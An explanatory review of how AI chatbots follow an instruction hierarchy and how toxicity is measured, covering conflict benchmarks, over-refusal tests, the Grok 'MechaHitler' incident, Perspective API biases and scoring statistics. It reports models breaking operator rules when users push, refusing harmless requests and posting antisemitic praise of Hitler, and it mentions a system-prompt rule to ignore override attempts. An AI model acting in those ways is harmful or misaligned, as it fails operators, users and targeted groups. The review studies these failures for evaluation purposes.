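Whether a model should follow an instruction depends partly on who gave it. OpenAI ranks its own system messages first, then messages from the developer (the operator, such as the parcel company), then the user's messages, then text returned by tools such as web search. Most researchers outside OpenAI use "system message" to mean the operator's text.

According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025), a model should apply the ranking by gathering all the instructions and dropping any that conflict with a higher-ranked one or that a later message of the same rank has replaced. Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default, so the model should treat the words "insult the reader" on a web page as information.

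Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a formula. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, counting down from the highest rank. The acceptable replies after each role are

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if that set is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

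The parcel company requires courteous replies of under 80 words. If a customer asks for an answer in French, the bot can meet both requirements, so it should write a short, courteous reply in French. If the customer asks the bot to "roast" them, meaning to mock them for fun, it can't do so while being strictly courteous, so it should follow the company's rule. The same request would be legitimate for a general chatbot with no courtesy rule.

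When a customer asks for a roast in French, the formula, taken literally, unnecessarily drops the French along with the roast. This happens because it treats everything the customer wants as one set, and no reply in that set is acceptable. The *Model Spec* more sensibly drops only the conflicting instruction.

OpenAI's rules about toxic text also have different levels of authority. No operator or user can override the ban on hateful content about protected groups. An explicit request overrides the rule against abusing individuals, so refusing to roast a balding professor who asks for it counts as a violation. The guideline against swearing has even less authority, and in the February edition, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override it.

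In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues for few unbreakable rules, because a model that obeyed only instructions OpenAI considered good for society would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI still makes moral judgments wherever it sets such a rule. For example, if a user wants an advertisement for a roommate, the model should refuse to write "no white people" but agree to write "no parents".

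### Testing what happens in a conflict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, tested whether models follow the ranking by giving them the same tasks in three forms. In the reference form, one user message contains everything. In the aligned form, the instructions are spread over several roles but agree. In the conflict form, a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher one, for instance when the system message asks for a list of the verbs in a text and the user asks for a Spanish translation. The benchmark has 3,538 examples, all scored by code. These are average scores for three models from 2024:

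| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama did the tasks slightly better than GPT-4o without a competing instruction, so inability to do them can't explain its score of 14. But a lost point doesn't always mean that a model obeyed the wrong person, because Zhang and colleagues also mark down replies that carry out both instructions or ask which one to follow, and a person in the model's place might well ask.

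Newer models do better on average, but they vary a lot. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 32 model configurations five times each for the security company HiddenLayer. When a user's request challenged a system rule, the models kept the rule 84.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 kept it 98.3% of the time and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. The type of rule also mattered, as models kept a ban on disparaging remarks in 96.4% of cases but a ban on using any tools in only 53.2%. The parcel company's courtesy rule is closer to the ban on disparaging remarks, so it may be one of the easier rules to enforce.

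The wording of the system prompt also helped. On 99 matched scenarios, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Compliance fell to 85.0% when the prompt also asked for a scripted refusal, but the model then had to both keep the rule and produce the script to count as compliant, so it may not have broken the original rule more often.

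Some models don't favour the operator. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) divides eight models into those that favour the system prompt, those that favour the user, and those for which the role makes no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. The researchers could still tell from its internal activity which side it would follow, and by altering that activity they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. They tried this on only one model and four kinds of conflict, all about format, wording or style, so the result may not extend to requests for abusive text.

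LLM judges can make the same mistake as the models they score. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), judges that compare two replies tend to pick the one that obeys the user and breaks the system prompt. On items taken from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A company that used such a judge to choose between two bots could end up with the one that customers can more easily persuade to break its rules. McCauley and colleagues avoided this by having code do much of the scoring and giving their judge a detailed rubric for the rest. The judge's pass or fail scores matched the human labels on all 300 replies that people had also labelled.

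OpenAI tests its models against its own rulebook, the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026; a different Guo) used 596 short conversations covering every part of the rulebook that concerns text. GPT-5 Thinking reads the rulebook, the conversation and a note on what compliance means in that case, then scores the reply from 1 to 7, with only a 6 or 7 counting as compliant. This method can cover every row of the table of outcomes, because the judge can fail a model both for writing the taunts and for refusing the roast.

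GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the judge, and it led GPT-5.4 Thinking by about a dozen prompts, so it may not be the better model. GPT-4o is at a disadvantage because OpenAI trained it before writing some of the rules. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are everyday ones and nobody weighted them by importance or frequency.

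### Refusing harmless requests

A model can score well on toxicity tests and many conflict tests by refusing too much. *XSTest* (2023) measures excessive refusal with safe prompts that a model may mistake for unsafe ones. Llama 2 refused many of them, which the researchers attributed to "lexical overfitting", meaning the model reacted to particular words regardless of what the sentence meant. It might, for example, refuse a request to "kill" text alerts. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Adding a safety prompt made models' replies safer but caused more false refusals.

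More recent tests check for over-refusal by pairing each conflict with a similar request that the model should grant. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues include tasks in which the system message gives a password and states that it isn't confidential. A model fails if it has learned to refuse whenever a password appears. GPT-5-Mini passed 79% of these tasks, and a version trained on the IH-Challenge data passed all of them. The training data included tasks of the same kind, so TensorTrust, a separate set of password tasks, is a fairer test. The pass rate there went from 91% to 90%. The large improvement didn't carry over to TensorTrust, but the training evidently didn't make over-refusal much worse either.

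The 32 configurations that McCauley and colleagues tested succeeded on 96.6% of requests compatible with the system's rule. These recent tests mostly cover passwords, formats and permissions, so a good score doesn't show that a model has stopped overreacting to words like "kill".

The IH-Challenge training improved obedience to the right person. The model's score on conflicts between developer and user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. With a safety policy in the system prompt, its unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and Guo and colleagues report that it stayed as helpful on those safety tests. But its ordinary answers got slightly worse. Its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and its user-preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions", which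 isn't quite accurate.

### Personas and the Grok episode

A system prompt can also make a model more toxic. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) used the system message to tell ChatGPT to speak exactly like one of 90 personas. The researchers then asked it about 123 subjects, including genders and races, and had it complete phrases. Some personas made it up to six times as toxic as it was by default.

Part of that increase in toxicity comes from following the instruction, because an accurate imitation of an abusive person is abusive. But ChatGPT was also more toxic about some groups than others, which the instruction hadn't requested. The finding is about a 2023 product and doesn't show how current models respond to personas.

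Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that on 8 July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Added instructions were part of the explanation for this failure.

xAI apologised a few days later and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it described as independent of the language model itself. The update was active for 16 hours, according to the statement as quoted by Wccftech. An outdated instruction had got into the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* summarises the company's account. xAI also said that Grok had received an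 instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

If that account is right, Grok was following its system prompt, and a test of obedience to the operator could have counted its praise of Hitler as a success. Ranking the operator above the user gives no protection when the harmful instruction comes from the operator. Only a rule that the operator can't override, like OpenAI's ban on hateful content, would have required the model to refuse.

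This account comes from the company responsible and may understate the model's role. Matching a post's tone and being willing to offend do not require praising Hitler, and another model might have followed both instructions without doing so. Running the same system prompt and posts through several models would show how much Grok's own model contributed. A toxicity test under the previous system prompt could easily have missed the problem, so operators need to repeat the test whenever they change the prompt.

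## The tools that score toxicity and their errors

If the parcel company's bot writes 100,000 replies a month, nobody can read them all, so software has to do most of the scoring. For most of the past decade, researchers used Perspective API for this. It was free and fast, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. As the service closes, researchers are turning to LLM judges and to guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. All these tools make mistakes, and when toxic replies are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases.

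### How Perspective turns text into a number

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe the model that Jigsaw released for ten languages in December 2021. It scores a text in four steps:

1. The model reads the text as bytes, the numeric codes that computers use for characters. A disguised spelling such as "1diot" therefore still shares most of its input with the ordinary word.
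2. At each position, the model weighs up blocks of one to four bytes and blends them into a shorter sequence of word-like pieces.
3. A neural network with 28 layers combines these pieces across the whole text.
4. A final layer produces one number, $z$, which the software converts into a score between 0 and 1 with $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Jigsaw first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of web pages and of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then trained the model on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. According to Jigsaw's documentation, which the software vendor ModsysML reproduces, between three and ten paid raters read each comment, and the label is the share who called it toxic, so a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic is labelled 0.6.

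Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty that depends on the label $y$ and the score $s$:

$$L = -\,y\log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

This penalty is smallest when $s = y$. If, on average, 60% of raters objected to comments of a certain kind, the best score for a new comment of that kind is 0.6.

### What a score of 0.8 means

A GitHub user quotes Jigsaw's example that the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic.

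The score therefore estimates what share of readers would find the text toxic, not how bad the text is. Suppose the parcel bot calls one customer an idiot, and nine out of ten readers find that toxic. It tells another customer that it knows which school their children attend. Half the readers find this toxic, and the other half take it for friendly small talk. The ideal scores would be 0.9 for the first message and 0.5 for the second, even though the second is more frightening.

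Hartmann and colleagues dispute even reading the score as a share of people. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real collection of comments. If a score of 0.8 is the probability that a text in that balanced set is toxic, texts with that score are four times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. Where only 5% of texts are toxic, the odds that such a text is toxic are $4 \times 5$ to 95, a probability of about 17%.

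The two accounts are partly compatible. The labels record the share of raters who judged a text toxic, but normalisation or applying the model to new kinds of text can move the scores away from those shares. To check whether a score of 0.8 means that 80% of readers would find a text toxic, researchers can collect ratings for texts that score about 0.8.

Most studies turn the score into a yes-or-no label by choosing a threshold. Jigsaw's documentation recommended 0.7 or 0.9 for studying harassment and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering data, while tests of language models usually use 0.5. Jigsaw also advised against fully automated moderation. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose a threshold without reporting it.

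### Words that raise the score of harmless text

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* compares the toxicity scores of two harmless sentences. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. Neither would count as toxic at a threshold of 50%, but a bot that often mentioned Black women would get a higher average score even if its comments were just as harmless.

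Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data. Most comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Checking individual labels couldn't have revealed this, because every label could be correct even though the collection was unbalanced.

Jigsaw tried to correct the imbalance but acknowledged in its Data Council slides that some bias remained. The bias had been worse for short comments, which is a problem when testing chatbots that write short replies.

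Lees and colleagues looked for the same error in 12 languages, using about two million sentences built from templates. In one test, they compared toxic sentences without an identity term to harmless sentences with one, and counted how often the toxic sentence scored higher. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", it did so at most half the time, which is no better than chance.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also flagged African American English disproportionately. The cause could be the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments, but outsiders can't tell which because Jigsaw didn't publish enough about any of them. Removing this kind of bias is difficult. VentureBeat describes work at the Allen Institute, a research organisation, in which classifiers flagged text from Black people too often even after treatment with the best available debiasing methods.

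### Abuse that the score misses

Lees and colleagues tested their model on covert toxicity, which includes condescending remarks that contain no insult, such as "Your English is surprisingly good." Even after extra training for this task, the model ranked a toxic text above a harmless one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Perspective scores text without the rest of the conversation, so it can't distinguish a villain's dialogue in a novel from abuse by a chatbot. It also mislabels comments that quote abuse to object to it. Fixing this would require giving the context to the raters as well as the model. According to TensorFlow's description of Civil Comments, a public dataset that Jigsaw labelled, the raters couldn't see the comment being answered.

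Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding by Talas and Hutchings (2023) that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. If the parcel bot wrote two polite paragraphs and then an insult, the insult might not affect the score.

### Differences between languages

In Jigsaw's own tests, the 2021 model ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 97.7% of the time in English, 97.4% in Chinese and 81.9% in Indonesian. The shortage of labelled comments in some languages probably contributed to these differences, since Jigsaw filled such gaps with machine-translated English comments.

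These figures measure agreement with Jigsaw's raters, so they can't reveal errors that the raters shared. Other researchers compared translations and found that scores differed by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also report that German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. If a company compared the average scores of its German and Hindi bots, the difference could come mainly from the tool's errors.

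Perspective's score also performed poorly when researchers used it to measure something other than toxicity. Gervais and colleagues (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared it with human labels for political incivility in congressional tweets, and the best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. Still, Perspective detected hate speech in realistic data better than academic models did. Its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

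### How retraining changed published results

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and slang change. But users couldn't choose which version they got, and Jigsaw warned that it wouldn't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of retraining by rescoring old texts with the API.

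They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that testers ask models to complete. In 2020, 21,744 of the openings scored above 0.5. In February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46%. (Pozzobon and colleagues give 49% in their text, but their table doesn't support that figure.)

Some of the changes were plainly corrections. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for a few openings with crude words rose. These are extreme cases, but they suggest that the newer version was better in at least some respects. Even so, old and new results were no longer comparable, because the same text could look less toxic if it was scored later.

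The HELM benchmark suite had this problem within about six months of its launch. Its maintainers scored each model's completions when they added the model and kept those scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the completions of all 37 models in April 2023, the share scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking from least to most toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd.

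The model's share of toxic completions fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but it passed 12 others because their results were so close together. The least toxic models hardly moved, so anyone choosing from the top of the list would have been fairly safe. The order in the middle, however, depended on when each model was added.

Retraining can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a technique for making models less toxic, had an expected maximum toxicity (a worst-case score, explained in the next section) of 33.2% when it was new. A few months later, the same completions scored 23.6%. UDDIA's developers had taken the figures for rival methods from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA compared less well with its rivals.

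They recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every model. The parcel company could do the same with a few hundred old replies, at almost no cost.

### One tool as labeller, filter and grader

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases, followed citations from datasets, and sorted the 241 papers they found by how researchers used Perspective:

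| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Studying online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticising the tool itself | 18 |

The first author sorted the papers by hand, mostly from passages that mention the tool. To check this, the researchers had a language model sort most of the papers too, and its labels for how the tool was used matched the first author's in 80% of cases. They then reviewed the disagreements and changed three labels. The counts are therefore reasonably reliable, though some papers evidently didn't fit neatly into one category.

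Researchers and developers used the same tool both to build language models and to test them, which is more worrying than the number of papers that used it. Researchers used its scores as labels for training classifiers and for methods that steer language models away from toxic text. Developers, including Google, used it to remove toxic text from training data. Evaluators then used it to grade the finished models.

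Suppose Perspective wrongly flags friendly uses of a reclaimed slur. A filter based on its scores removes those uses from the training data, so most of the remaining examples of the word, if any, are abusive. The trained model avoids the word, and Perspective rates its output as low in toxicity. This rating can't show that the model has become worse at understanding people who use the word among friends, because the same error affects both the filter and the rating.

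Hartmann and colleagues support this argument with their survey and with earlier findings about bias, but they haven't measured the size of the effect. Somebody could measure it by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then testing both with an independent scorer and with people from the affected groups.

### The closure and the requirements for a replacement

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model's replies or to check an old result by repeating it.

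Hartmann and colleagues preserved what they could by running 77 public datasets through the service between May and August 2026 and releasing scores for 5.9 million texts. Each record has six scores and the query date, which is the closest substitute for a version number. The release doesn't include the texts, so users have to fetch them from the original datasets. Developers can use the collection to compare a new classifier with Perspective on identical texts, but not to score new model replies.

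Hartmann and colleagues also list ten requirements for a replacement:

| Requirement | What a replacement needs |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version for every model, dataset and metric |
| Validity | A stated construct, with the conditions in which it applies |
| Context | Information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree |
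| Languages | Separate published results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software, free of any one company and separate from the systems it tests |
| Transparency | Open model weights, training data and instructions to raters |
| Legitimacy | A definition worked out with affected communities, with disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Regular outside audits, published along with any repairs |
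| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions |

Some of these requirements can conflict with privacy. A tool that considers who is speaking to whom has to process personal data, and publishing details about raters could expose them. Funding is another obstacle, because a classifier needs maintenance for longer than a typical research grant lasts. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate the cost and haven't tested a tool that meets their requirements.

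Shared management has precedents. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing models, and handed it to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, existing classifiers fall short. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen categories, but users call it by a model name ending in "latest", and the model that name refers to can change.

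### Guard models and LLM judges

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models that people can download. The user supplies a policy and a text, and the model predicts a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". If $z_u$ and $z_s$ are its scores for those two words as the next token, the software can compute

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}$$

This number is the model's confidence in a word. Like Perspective's score, it doesn't measure severity, and it may be quite different from the share of people who would object.

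An LLM judge is a general-purpose model used to label toxicity. It can read the whole conversation, so it may recognise the novelist's request. It can also explain its label, which may help a person spot a misunderstanding but doesn't prove the label is right.

The written policy is an advantage over Perspective because the parcel company can specify that insulting a customer is unsafe and that quoting a customer's insult to answer it is safe. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, though, this lets whoever writes the policy define what is unsafe, and people rarely track versions of their prompts. With a downloaded model, poor version tracking is a problem of habit more than technology, because a company can save the model and the exact policy and run both again years later.

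A policy can also cover more than toxicity. If the parcel company used the broad definition of "unsafe" from the DICES dataset, its bot could get a high unsafe rate for recommending a brand of packing tape. To measure toxicity, the company should count only the categories that cover abuse.

To validate the new tool, the company has people label a sample of the bot's replies without seeing the tool's results. It then calculates the tool's sensitivity (the share of toxic replies it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies it flags) for each language. Labels from Perspective can't replace the human ones, because they would only show how closely the new tool agrees with the old one.

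Even a perfect match on 300 replies, which McCauley and colleagues reported for their judge, leaves some doubt about the judge's accuracy. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of scoring all 300 correctly.

A reply's style and length can also mislead a judge. A toxicity judge might miss an insult that follows a polite apology, much as self-praise misled He and colleagues' instruction-following judge. It may also give little weight to one nasty sentence in a long, helpful reply.

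The company can test for both problems by adding polite openings and harmless paragraphs to replies that people have already labelled. If the judge's labels change, people should also read some of the altered replies, since an apology can sometimes make a remark less offensive.

Scores also depend on the choice of judge. Ding and colleagues' judges often gave the same answer different scores, and a judge may be less accurate in some languages than in others.

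Online judges can also change without notice, as Perspective did, though the evidence that this has already happened is fairly weak. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that a strong preference effect with GPT-4o as the judge vanished between May and June 2026, and attributes this to a silent update. But the effect returned when Liu repeated the test on 27 June, so a fault in the earlier June run is also a plausible explanation.

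### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 0.1% of the parcel bot's replies are toxic, and a scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 replies, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless replies, 99% of the same scorer's flags would be correct. Developers often validate classifiers on sets with far more toxic text than real traffic contains, so a high share of correct flags on those sets is weak evidence that the flags will be correct in everyday use.

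With a higher threshold, the scorer raises fewer false alarms but misses more toxic replies. If a stricter threshold lowered the sensitivity to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the scorer would flag 60 toxic replies and about 50 harmless ones. The measured rate of 0.11% would be close to the true rate, but only because the false alarms happen to offset the toxic replies that the scorer missed.

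### Correcting the measured rate

If the true rate is $p$, the sensitivity is $S$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the scorer flags a share

$$m = Sp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{S-f}$$

In the example, $(0.01089-0.01)/(0.9-0.01)$ is 0.001, which recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

This correction is exact only because the example supplies exact error rates. If the false-positive rate were really 0.9% and the company assumed 1%, the true rate would be 0.21%, double the corrected figure. If the company entered 1.1%, the formula would give a negative rate, which is impossible. When the true rate is much smaller than the false-positive rate, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either one causes a large relative error in the result.

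People must label many replies to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough. If they labelled 1,000 harmless replies and the scorer flagged ten, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. The corrected toxicity rate could then be anything from zero to nearly 0.8%. To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero, the company would need roughly 50,000 labelled harmless replies, even if nothing else were uncertain. If people labelled 50,000 random replies instead, they would find about 50 toxic ones, and the company could estimate the rate from that count without the formula.

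The correction also fails when error rates from one setting don't apply in another. Suppose two bots each give toxic replies 0.1% of the time, but one works for a charity that helps gay refugees. Its harmless replies contain more identity terms, so the scorer wrongly flags 1.5% of its harmless replies, compared with 1% of the other bot's. If testers correct both bots' results with the 1% figure, the charity's bot appears to be toxic in 0.66% of replies, more than six times the rate of the other bot. Testers therefore need separate error rates for each model, language and type of conversation they compare.

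The formula also doesn't help if the scorer flags toxic and harmless replies almost equally often, because $S-f$ is then close to zero. When people disagree about which replies are toxic, the corrected rate still depends on whose labels the testers used to calculate $S$ and $f$.

For rare abuse, it is usually better to have people read the flagged replies. In the example, reading the 1,089 flagged replies would turn up 90 toxic ones and establish that the rate is at least 0.09%. The ten that the scorer missed are much harder to find, because a random sample of 3,000 unflagged replies would contain none of them about 74% of the time. The company can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from replies that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. But that won't help much with polite, covert abuse, which may score no higher than an ordinary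 delivery notice.

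## Turning toxicity scores into a rate

A toxicity test gives thousands of scores, one for each completion, and researchers usually reduce them to one or two figures. The choice of figure matters because a model that writes a toxic completion about 3% of the time can have a published "toxicity probability" near 50%. Most of the figures in use originated with RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence openings whose scores changed when Jigsaw retrained Perspective.

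### How RealToxicityPrompts works

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested how readily models turn toxic when they continue text from the web. They built and used the collection in four steps:

1. They started from about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to in reasonably popular posts, and split the pages into sentences.
2. Perspective scored the sentences, and the researchers drew 25,000 from each of four bands: below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and above. Only about 2% of the pages were toxic, so a plain random sample would have contained few toxic sentences.
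3. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. Perspective scored the prompts separately, and those above 0.5 counted as toxic.
4. Each model wrote 25 completions of every prompt, with at most 20 tokens each, and Perspective scored the completions without the prompts.

More than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be openings of toxic sentences, because half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole but only about 22% of the prompts were. This makes the original human endings a poor baseline for a model. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, attributes the high toxicity of human endings after mild prompts to how the researchers had sampled the original sentences.

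These were the results for five models of 2018 to 2020:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL imitating Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

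Toxicity varies much less between models than between the two kinds of prompt. Without a prompt, CTRL was clearly less toxic than the other models when it wrote in the style of Wikipedia, but prompting removed most of that advantage. Gehman and colleagues also found 1,225 prompts that led every model in the table to produce at least one completion scoring 0.9. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic, but others just opened a quotation or ended with words like "full of".

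### Four statistics from one set of scores

Let $t_{ij}$ be the score of completion $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts and $k$ completions of each. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The four common statistics are:

$$\text{mean toxicity} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_i\sum_j t_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{toxic fraction} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_i\sum_j \mathbf{1}[t_{ij}>0.5]$$

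$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j t_{ij}>0.5\right] \qquad\qquad \text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j t_{ij}$$

Suppose the parcel company sends its bot four messages and collects five replies to each, with these invented scores:

| Customer's message | Scores of the five replies | Highest | Number above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a delivery date | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
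| Reports a damaged box | 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Complains about the driver | 0.30, 0.45, 0.49, 0.40, 0.36 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Swears at the bot | 0.90, 0.70, 0.10, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.90 | 3 |

The 20 scores add up to 6, so mean toxicity is 0.30. Four of the 20 replies are toxic, so the toxic fraction is 20%. Two of the four messages got at least one toxic reply, so toxicity probability is 50%. The highest scores for each message average 0.52, which is the expected maximum toxicity.

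Only the toxic fraction is the share of replies scored as toxic. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic reply, so it counts the damaged-box prompt, with one toxic reply, the same as the swearing-customer prompt, with three. Expected maximum toxicity averages each prompt's highest score, so it isn't a rate. A value of 0.49 could mean that every prompt's worst reply scored 0.49, or that half the prompts had a worst reply scoring 0.98 and the rest had only replies scoring 0.

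The statistics can also rank models differently. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, tested six multilingual models on the languages with the most training text. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest mean toxicity, 0.197, but the lowest toxicity probability, 26.4%. The largest BLOOMZ model, which is open, had a mean of 0.182 and a probability of 34.2%. This could happen if many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores were moderate, or if its ten completions of each prompt were so similar that the toxic ones were concentrated in a few prompts. Jain and colleagues write that all their metrics showed similar trends, and they report mostly the mean, but in this comparison the choice of metric changes which model looks most toxic.

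### The number of completions

Toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity both rise with $k$, as *Aya Model* (2024), a report on another multilingual model, points out. If each completion has an independent chance $q$ of being toxic, the toxicity probability is $1-(1-q)^k$, by the same arithmetic as for the parcel bot's refund promises. Researchers have used several values of $k$. HELM used 5, according to Pozzobon and colleagues, and the experiments in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) used 20. The same model, with $q$ fixed at 2%, would get these results:

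| Completions per prompt | Who used this number | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | HELM | 10% |
| 10 | Jain and colleagues | 18% |
| 20 | *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* | 33% |
| 25 | Gehman and colleagues | 40% |

The mean and the toxic fraction don't have this problem. Extra completions make them more precise but don't push them up.

The formula can also convert a toxicity probability back into a toxic fraction. If all the prompts were equally risky, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts would correspond to a toxic fraction of only 2.6%. The real fraction must have been higher, because some prompts were riskier than others and extra toxic completions of the same prompt don't raise the toxicity probability. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 more recently and found that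 4.2% of completions scored above 0.5. The 48% and 4.2% figures can both be right, because the first counts prompts and the second counts completions.

Unequal values of $k$ can make a comparison unfair even within one paper. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One of them, PPLM, steers the model while it writes. It took 14 seconds per completion, so they drew only 10 completions per prompt instead of 25. PPLM's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 17%, against 23% for further training on non-toxic text. With 25 completions, PPLM's figure could have stayed at 17% if the same prompts always produced toxic text, or risen to $1-0.83^{2.5}$, or 37%, if every prompt carried the same risk. The published figures therefore don't establish which method was better on this measure.

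Pozzobon and colleagues report that HELM counts identical completions only once when calculating the toxic fraction, but still divides by five. A model that gave the same toxic completion five times would therefore score 20% on that prompt instead of 100%. HELM's settings probably did make all five completions identical for some models.

The right $k$ depends on how many outputs each user sees. The parcel company sends each customer one reply, so it should measure the fraction of replies that are toxic. A writing tool that shows ten drafts at once exposes its user to the most toxic of them, so $k = 10$ is appropriate there.

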